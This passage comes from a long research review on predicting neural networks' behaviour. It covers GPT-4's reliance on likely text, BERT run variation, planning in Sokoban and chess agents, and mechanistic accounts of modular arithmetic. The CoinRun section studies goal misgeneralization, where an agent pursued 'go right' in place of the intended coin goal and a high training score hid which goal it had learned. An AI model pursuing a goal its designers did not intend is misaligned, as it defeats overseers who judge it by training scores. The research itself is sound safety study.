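| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 (common) | 82% | Shift of 2 (rare) | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters (common) | 76% | From second letters (rare) | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order (common) | 80% | Reverse order (rare) | 32% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
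| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Likely answer | 83% | Unlikely answer | 28% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, and GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these and below 3% on the other 22. The size of the shift can't explain why GPT-4 could undo shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. Sorting provides a control. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times more common in web text than mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% on sorting them in descending order.

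In one result that did not fit, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data, which they could not inspect, may have had a different mix of documents.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted which wrong answers would appear, without examining any of the models' weights. They changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, encoded the result by shifting each letter 13 places, and asked two language models to decode it. Both models gave the original, more likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 wrote "own" where the correct word was "owl", and "others" where it was "otters".

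Other errors need a different explanation. When decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", although "decryption" is a much rarer word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this error to the prompt, which was about ciphers.

The predictions in *Embers of Autoregression* are mostly comparisons, such as "this is harder than that". They do not include how often GPT-4 will fail, or which of the 100 likely sentences will be among the 49% it decodes wrongly. A mechanistic model could improve on this by identifying those sentences. The analysis also leaves out instruction tuning, the later training that makes a language model follow requests. In the peer-reviewed version, McCoy and colleagues (2024) justify this omission by pointing out that next-word prediction makes up the bulk of training.

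### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, was an early test of what happens when training changes. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs, to work through problems in a hidden series of steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*

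On the shift cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. Both scores improved greatly, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. Task rarity affected o1 far less. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters, the rarer task, with 99.9%.

A difference in difficulty may not show up in near-perfect scores, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though its accuracy was nearly equal. But three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks showed almost no difference in token use.

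They concluded that predictions from training must consider every kind of training the model received. Rewards for correct reasoning should improve performance on these tasks, and any remaining influence of next-word prediction should still favour likely text. The results fit this combined account, but its predictions are less precise than those of the original because it doesn't specify how the two influences will balance.

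These figures come from older models, and there appears to be no published rerun of the tests on models from 2025 or 2026. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* still illustrates the effect with GPT-4. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) makes the related claim that language models "encode and temper a unigram prior", an expectation based only on how common each token is. Whether newer systems still decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones is an open question, and a test would probably need to use harder tasks or compare token counts to detect a difference.

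### Predicting how a network learns from its prompt

Knowing the training task can also make numerical predictions possible. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The paper uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under certain constraints.

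In one of their three settings, each training sequence lists balls drawn from one of a fixed collection of urns, and the network predicts the next ball. Suppose there are two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the first three balls are red, red and blue. A memorising predictor considers only these two urns. The first urn is four times as likely to produce this sequence, so the predictor gives it a probability of 0.8, and the chance that the next ball is red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A generalising predictor allows for an urn with any mixture. It adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

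The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss in training, so the objective alone would lead us to expect memorisation throughout. But in networks trained on a moderate number of urns, behaviour first resembles the generalising predictor and only later the memorising one. To explain the order, Wurgaft and colleagues added two assumptions: that training favours simpler solutions, and that each further training step provides less new evidence than the one before. They calculate a score:

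η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the other predictor's, and ΔK is how much more complex it is, as estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The numbers α and γ set how fast evidence accumulates, and β sets how heavily complexity counts within ΔK. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising predictor's. If η is 0, each gets half the weight, and the predicted chance of red in the example is 0.64.

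Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs under some training conditions and then predicted the outputs under others. They repeated this while varying the width of the networks, the length of the input and the size of the tasks. In the urn setting, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. When the network had to infer a linear formula from examples, the predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in its outputs. In a classification setting, the average agreement was 0.92.

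The formula also led to new predictions. One is that the time before memorisation takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The experiments confirmed this, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. Another is that networks trained on very many tasks should drift slowly towards memorisation. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this drift, whereas earlier research had reported movement only towards generalisation.

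These predictions require no access to the network's weights, but fitting them requires some of its outputs. They also cover only sequences from tasks used in training, in settings where two predictors explain most of the network's behaviour. They are a demanding baseline in those settings, because a mechanistic account could improve on them only by predicting the small remaining differences or the effects of interventions.

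### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT further on the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier that produced the answer. Hubinger cited variation between runs like these as evidence of path dependence. The data came from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

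On 9,815 new pairs from the same source, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. With error rates of about 16%, any two networks could have disagreed on up to 32% of pairs, and would have disagreed on at least 27% if their errors were independent. On average, two networks disagreed on only 6.9%, because they made many of the same mistakes. All 100 were wrong about the same 526 pairs, some of which arguably had incorrect labels.

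We can calculate from these averages that when one network mislabels an example, another gives the same wrong label between 57% and 78% of the time, depending on how often the two give different wrong labels. A second BERT therefore looks like an excellent model of the first when scored on the first's errors.

McCoy, Min and Linzen then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. HANS has only two labels, so the best and worst networks disagreed on 66.2% of these pairs, despite their nearly identical scores on MNLI.

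If an observer had assumed that all these networks use the word-overlap shortcut, that assumption would have predicted at least 96% of each network's answers for pairs with a passive, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor". For the pairs with subject and object exchanged, it would have predicted all of one network's answers but only 34% of another's. The same approximate model can therefore be reliable for one kind of unfamiliar input and unreliable for another, and an observer could not detect this difference from the MNLI scores.

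Networks with an error rate of 16% can differ widely, but the problem also occurs at much lower error rates. McCoy, Min and Linzen describe a 2018 experiment in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in sequences. All scored above 99% on familiar sequences, so any two disagreed on less than 2% of them. On the test of unfamiliar sequences where their results varied most, accuracy ranged from close to 0% to over 90%.

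Researchers call a learning problem underspecified when the training data and objective leave several different solutions open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by training several models under constraints that make them differ, and counting how many can be found. It concludes that minimising average training error cannot guarantee good performance out of distribution, and that developers need to supply more information about the task.

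For BERT, the weights contain some of the missing information. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 networks by whether a path of low loss connected their weights. These groups nearly matched the division between networks that relied on word overlap and those that made more use of grammar. Someone who knew only the training objective and the MNLI scores could not have told the two groups apart. Biderman and colleagues cite later research that also links such groups to different internal mechanisms.

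## Game-playing agents predicted as planners

Games are a good test of Hubinger's explicit-search model, in which a network generates candidate plans, scores them and acts on the best one. Researchers know what planning in a game looks like and can build levels that require it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts that search algorithms have in common: a way to represent states of the game, a transition model that gives the state each action leads to, a heuristic for deciding which states to explore next, and a value function for choosing between plans when the search ends.

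An observer who thinks that an agent searches can make four predictions before looking inside it. The agent's plan should be readable from its activations before it acts, and editing that plan should change its actions to match. More computation before the first move should improve its play, and it should find another route when something blocks the first one. The last two predictions might also come from a black-box baseline based only on watching the agent play, but the first two could not, because they concern activations.

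### Sokoban and a network with no built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. It cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The best-studied Sokoban network is the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in passes called ticks. A layer updates a square mainly from the squares around it, so detailed information spreads about one square at a time.

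Training is model-free, meaning the designers give the network neither a model of the game's rules nor a search procedure. It learns from rewards alone: 10 points for solving a level, one point for each box it pushes onto a target, minus one for each box it pushes off, and a small penalty for every step.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. An agent could reach that score by searching or by applying many rules of thumb, so they examined the trained agent's internals.

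### Reading the plan and editing it

Bush and colleagues tried to predict from the agent's activations which way, if any, it would next push a box off each square. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations for each possible answer. For each square, the probe received only that square's 32 activations, and it had only 160 weights, so it could not have solved the level by itself.

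When the second-layer probe predicted that a box would move up from a square, it was right 91% of the time, and it found 92% of the squares where this later happened. A control probe that read the board directly, including the eight neighbouring squares, found only 31% of them. Probes for the agent's own steps were somewhat less accurate.

The control rules out the possibility that the probe was just recognising nearby walls and boxes. A stronger baseline would be an ordinary Sokoban solver. Anyone who knows that the agent solves nearly every level could compute a short solution and guess that the agent will follow it. But a solver can't predict how the agent will behave when someone edits the network's activations.

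Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plan was an ordered list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action a certain number of steps ahead from all of a layer's stored numbers. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the ones for single squares, but they did only a little better than probes given just the board. The network's plan is more like a map with arrows on it. The explicit-search model doesn't specify the form of the plan, so an observer using it could have guessed a list of actions and looked for the wrong thing.

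To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited one layer at a time, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

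| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, and the edits to box routes failed fairly often. But the edits usually produced the detour that Bush and colleagues had chosen, and general disruption is a much less plausible explanation for that than for a drop in performance.

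### More time to compute

Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels, each containing a trap. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps before acting, it solved the vast majority.

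In a similar set of levels, the agent needed more time when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This fits a plan that grows backwards from the end of the corridor and has to reach the entrance before the agent moves. Adding an arrow to the map to show the agent stepping into the corridor let it solve, without waiting, levels that it would otherwise have failed.

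The explicit-search model correctly predicted that extra time would help. But under normal conditions, the agent fell into the trap on all 200 levels. Predicting whether a searching agent will succeed therefore also requires knowing how far its search gets in the time available.

The agent's response to changes in the walls was mixed as well. In five published examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route after the first step, and each time the map changed to show a route around it. In five others they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, and the map changed in only three. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. Since they chose the examples as illustrations, we can't use the counts to estimate how often the map adapts.

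Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar maps in a ResNet, a network that passes the board through many layers and keeps no memory between moves. Its map of box pushes became more accurate over roughly the first ten layers. This kind of planning may therefore not require recurrent memory.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC agent and traced how its weights produce the map. They often didn't need a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represent routes. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right.

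The network starts by marking squares next to boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight. If a path hits a wall, the square there takes a negative value. The same kernels carry this value back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path develop. Where several directions compete on one square, the strongest suppresses the rest.

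Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by making the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in places where part of a path would otherwise have faded. The change preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store moves in roughly the next ten steps. The researchers think negative values have other uses in the short-term channels.

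Taufeeque and colleagues also erased the information that the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements to make the agent take a different action succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes' reliance on some channels that vary with the plan but don't control it. An accurate probe is therefore weaker evidence of what controls the plan than a successful edit is.

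The mechanism has a counterpart for each part of a search algorithm, though some are loose.

| Part of a search algorithm | What the Sokoban network has |
|---|---|
| Representation of states | A map of future pushes and steps |
| Transition model | Weights that extend a path to the next square, and negative values for impossible moves |
| Heuristic | Many paths grow at once, preferably in straight lines |
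| Value function | Competition between paths, which the first to connect usually wins |

Of the parts of a planner, the value function matches the network least closely. Training penalises every step, so a value function that reflected the reward would prefer shorter routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the stored values do not measure route length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because a shorter route takes less time to connect a box to a target.

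The network might pick the shortest route or the first route to connect. Both explanations give the same predictions on most ordinary levels, so researchers tested them by starting a level with two partly built paths already in the network's memory. One path was 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Only the second explanation, that the network picks the first route to connect, accounts for these choices.

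The detailed account also explains a failure on large boards. The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards and could solve a certain zigzag level only at sizes up to 15 × 15. A textbook search program would need more time on a larger board but would still find the route. In the network, the values along a path fade as the path gets longer, because training never required them to extend that far. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, the agent solved the level at sizes up to 25 × 25. Someone who knew only that the agent searches would have had no reason to try this. Larger multipliers could make the plan get stuck in a loop.

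Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. The account is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser because it pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This is reasonable if the term covers any process of that kind. The network fits Hubinger's more specific model less well, since the same weights extend routes and help to decide between them, and no separate step scores finished plans. Hubinger's model is wrong in this respect, but it still predicted that the network would have a readable plan, what editing the plan would do, and that extra time would help.

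### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence came from a network built to win at chess. Leela Chess Zero combines this network with a conventional search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each square of the board like a token. Given a position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass.

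Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best line of play after it. The third move, counting both players' moves, is the solver's second. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered position and measured the effect on the winning first move.

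When they did this on the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the winning move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest drop from doing this on any of 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The network's choice of first move therefore depends heavily on information stored at the square where a later move would land.

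They also found that a single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the best third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

These figures come from puzzles selected to favour look-ahead, so they do not measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed.

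Following one good line is also not a full search, because a search has to compare alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The way it does this varies greatly with the position.

Even when look-ahead is present, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper argues that learned priors, general preferences acquired in training, can override look-ahead. An observer could therefore describe one of the network's mechanisms correctly and still predict the wrong move.

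### The coin at the end of the level

The Sokoban and chess researchers could mostly take the agent's goal for granted, but in CoinRun observers would have got the goal wrong. Hubinger's example of an agent that learned to go right instead of to get the coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021). The agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, and only the coin earned it points. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place, the agents could still get through the levels but often missed the coin.

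Suppose one observer models such an agent as a competent player that wants the coin, and another as a competent player that wants to reach the right-hand end. Both expect it to avoid enemies on new levels, because this helps with either goal. They disagree only about levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end. Training included no such levels, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other, and the earlier limit on disagreement gives no guarantee for these levels.

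An agent can often collect the coin without seeking it out. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, but it did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often on the way. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

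For a different baseline, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent ran into it by accident. By this measure, agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than if they had ignored it completely. "It goes right" is therefore a better model than "it wants the coin", but it may also be slightly wrong.

More varied training changed the agents' goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often if it had been in a random place in more of their training levels. Randomising a couple of percent of the levels was enough to change the goal, as people noted in the later debate about counting arguments. Suppose that the coin is in a random place in 2% of levels and an agent that ignores it still gets it in 55% of those. The agent then loses 2% × 45%, or 0.9%, of the available reward. An agent could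 therefore score above 99% in training with either goal, and an observer could not tell from a high score alone which one it had.

Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over just the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. The 2023 paper describes another remedy, an agent called ACE, that works without changing the original training levels. ACE continued to learn on levels with the coin moved but received no information about rewards there. The paper reports that it generalised to the intended goal.

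None of these experiments establishes that the CoinRun agents plan. Quick reactions to nearby obstacles might be enough to play the game well. An observer could have predicted from the agents' training record that they would stay competent, since the new levels contained the same kinds of obstacle. The explicit-search model is even less informative about the goal. In that model, an agent looks for actions that serve some objective, but the observer has to supply the objective, and the obvious candidate was the one the designers intended.

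The Sokoban agent's preference for the first route to connect is a milder case of the same problem. Training rewarded short routes, and on ordinary levels the two preferences usually lead to the same choice. Taufeeque and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew where the network stores its routes and could make the two preferences conflict. The CoinRun researchers distinguished their agent's possible goals by moving the coin. They did not need to know how the network worked inside, but they did need to suspect that the agent might be heading for the wall.

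## Small arithmetic networks with rival explanations

The two accounts of the CoinRun agent made different predictions once researchers moved the coin, but rival accounts of a small arithmetic network can predict the same answer for every possible input. The trained networks usually make no mistakes, so anyone who knows the task can predict those answers too. To be useful, a mechanistic account has to predict something else, such as how close the network comes to a mistake or what happens when someone removes part of it.

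### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these pairs long before it could answer the others correctly, a pattern known as grokking.

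Researchers found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. With a modulus of 7, each step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, start with their angles, which are 257.1° and 205.7°. These add up to 462.9°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to do this in steps:

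- Look up the inputs. For 5, the cosine is −0.223 and the sine is −0.975. For 4, they are −0.901 and −0.434.
- Find the cosine of the total angle, which is cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223.
- Find its sine, which is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975.
- Give each possible answer c the score cos(2π(9 − c)/7), which the network can calculate from the last two results and the cosine and sine of c's own angle.

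The answer 2 scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62, while 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90. The network gives the answer with the highest score.

### How much error the answer can survive

The gap between the score of the chosen answer and that of the runner-up is the margin. Here it is 1 − 0.62, or about 0.38. Suppose that the network's real scores differ from these cosines by at most ε. The right answer may then score up to ε less than the account predicts, and a runner-up up to ε more, so the gap shrinks by at most 2ε. The answer cannot change if:

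2ε < margin

With a modulus of 7, an approximate account can be wrong about all seven scores and still be certain to predict the answer, as long as each error is below about 0.19.

A single circle gives much less protection against errors with a modulus of 113. Adjacent numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer's neighbours score 0.9985. The margin is 0.0015, so an error of 0.0008 in each score could change the answer.

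The network can space the numbers differently by moving several steps round the circle for each number, and the number of steps is the frequency. At frequency 14, the right answer's neighbours are far from it on the circle, but an answer that differs from it by 8 scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency only rearranges the numbers among the same 113 positions, so no frequency has a wider margin than any other.

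Adding frequencies together widens the margin. Frequency 35 gives the answer 8 places from the right answer a score of −0.990, which cancels the high score from frequency 14. The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would have an average score of 1 and no other answer would have more than 0.52, so the margin would be 0.48, about 300 times wider than with one frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers later proved that this kind of solution maximises the margin.

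### Testing the addition account

Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's scores, and it explained 95% of their variation. That figure is an average, so the fit could still be far enough off on some inputs to change the answer. But when they replaced the network's scores with the fitted ones, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The lower loss means the simplified account does the task slightly better than the network. This suggests that what it leaves out is mostly noise, but it also means the account overstates the network's confidence. A model that always gave the right answer would do even better, so the improvement alone is weak evidence about the mechanism.

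Removing frequencies is a better test, because someone who knew only the task would have no reason to expect frequency 14 to matter more than 15. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other did not increase it. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

They also approximated the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with formulas that each used a single frequency. Replacing the real activations with these formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

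Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. One used frequencies 40, 44 and 53. Someone who knows only the general algorithm can predict that each network will depend on a few frequencies, but has to look inside the network to find out which ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the algorithm's trigonometric formulas in a quite different kind of network, an image generator that adds numbers written as letters.

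### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much information to take from each position. The other had fixed attention, which could not vary with the input. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly.

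The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other used an algorithm they call the pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two inputs. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer.

The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLU because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With a modulus of 7, the pizza's score for each possible answer c is:

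|cos(π(a − b)/7)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is largest when the inputs are equal and shrinks as they approach opposite sides of the circle. Every pair in this table has the answer 2.

| Inputs | Clock's margin | Pizza's score for 2 | Pizza's score for runners-up | Pizza's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
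| 0 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 6 and 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they would fail differently. An error of 0.1 in each score could not change any of the clock's answers, but it could change the pizza's answer for 6 and 3, where errors of about 0.04 could be enough. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and the pizza gives every answer a score of zero. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another.

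Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart. They measured how much the right answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, on a scale where 1 means no dependence. The network with ordinary attention scored 0.85 and the one with fixed attention scored 0.17. This test requires only the networks' output scores, but it cannot be done with the final answers alone.

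Another test compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs' internal vectors. The pizza algorithm depends on the sum of the two vectors, so the same small change to either vector should have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

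Finally, they removed all but one circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the pizza account predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

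The clock formula is wrong about this network, but it still predicts all the network's answers before the damage and three quarters of the variation in its scores afterwards. It does not correctly predict which additions will fail. The formula also failed to predict that, in the network it was meant to describe, the right answer's score would vary with the sum of the inputs when only one circle was left. Zhong and colleagues could only suggest that the last step of the algorithm was imperfect.

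They then trained many networks with attention between these extremes. Stronger attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to it. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clear circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Perfect addition is therefore weak evidence that a network uses either algorithm.

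### Multiplication through logarithms

Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but in earlier analyses they seemed to use all the frequencies at once instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was because the analyses placed the numbers on the circle in their usual order.

With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. The position of a number in this list is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 5 by 4, the network can add their positions, 5 and 4, to get 9. The list repeats every six steps, so position 9 is the same as position 3, where the number is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

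In this order, a few frequencies are enough to describe the numbers, and the network turns out to multiply by adding angles on a circle. The earlier analyses measured the same networks but used an order that hid this simple rule.

### Three accounts of a network that combines shuffles

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this, and can all be undone, a group. Unlike in addition or multiplication of numbers, the order of two rearrangements can change the result. Researchers have trained small networks to output the combined rearrangement for each of the 14,400 ordered pairs, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

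*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square grid of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. For rotations, the matrices contain cosines and sines, so the clock is a special case.

To score a possible answer, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer. If the answer is right, the two matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The score is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is highest when the matrices cancel.

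The network they studied in most detail used two representations. In the "standard" representation, the score is the number of cards left in place minus one. The right answer scores 4 and a wrong one at most 2, because no shuffle can move just one card. The "sign" representation gives 1 if the leftover shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. If the network simply added the two scores, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2. The margin would grow from 2 to 3, much as extra frequencies widen the margin for addition.

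This account did well in their tests. The two scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output, and using them alone reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the combined matrix for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the parts classed as noise under this account did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues found similar results for seven groups, though the networks learned different representations in different training runs.

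*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gave a different account of the same networks. For example, a neuron's output might depend on whether card 2 ends up in position 4. One number in the neuron depends on where the first shuffle puts card 2, and another on which place the second shuffle moves to position 4. If the two places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. When the neuron is on, it raises the scores of shuffles that put card 2 somewhere else. The cosets in the title are sets of shuffles that share such a property. Stander and colleagues also supported their account with interventions.

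*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both accounts were right about individual neurons but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU multiplies the matrices. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs should cancel, but not how large they should be at other times, so a network could fit that description and still give many wrong answers.

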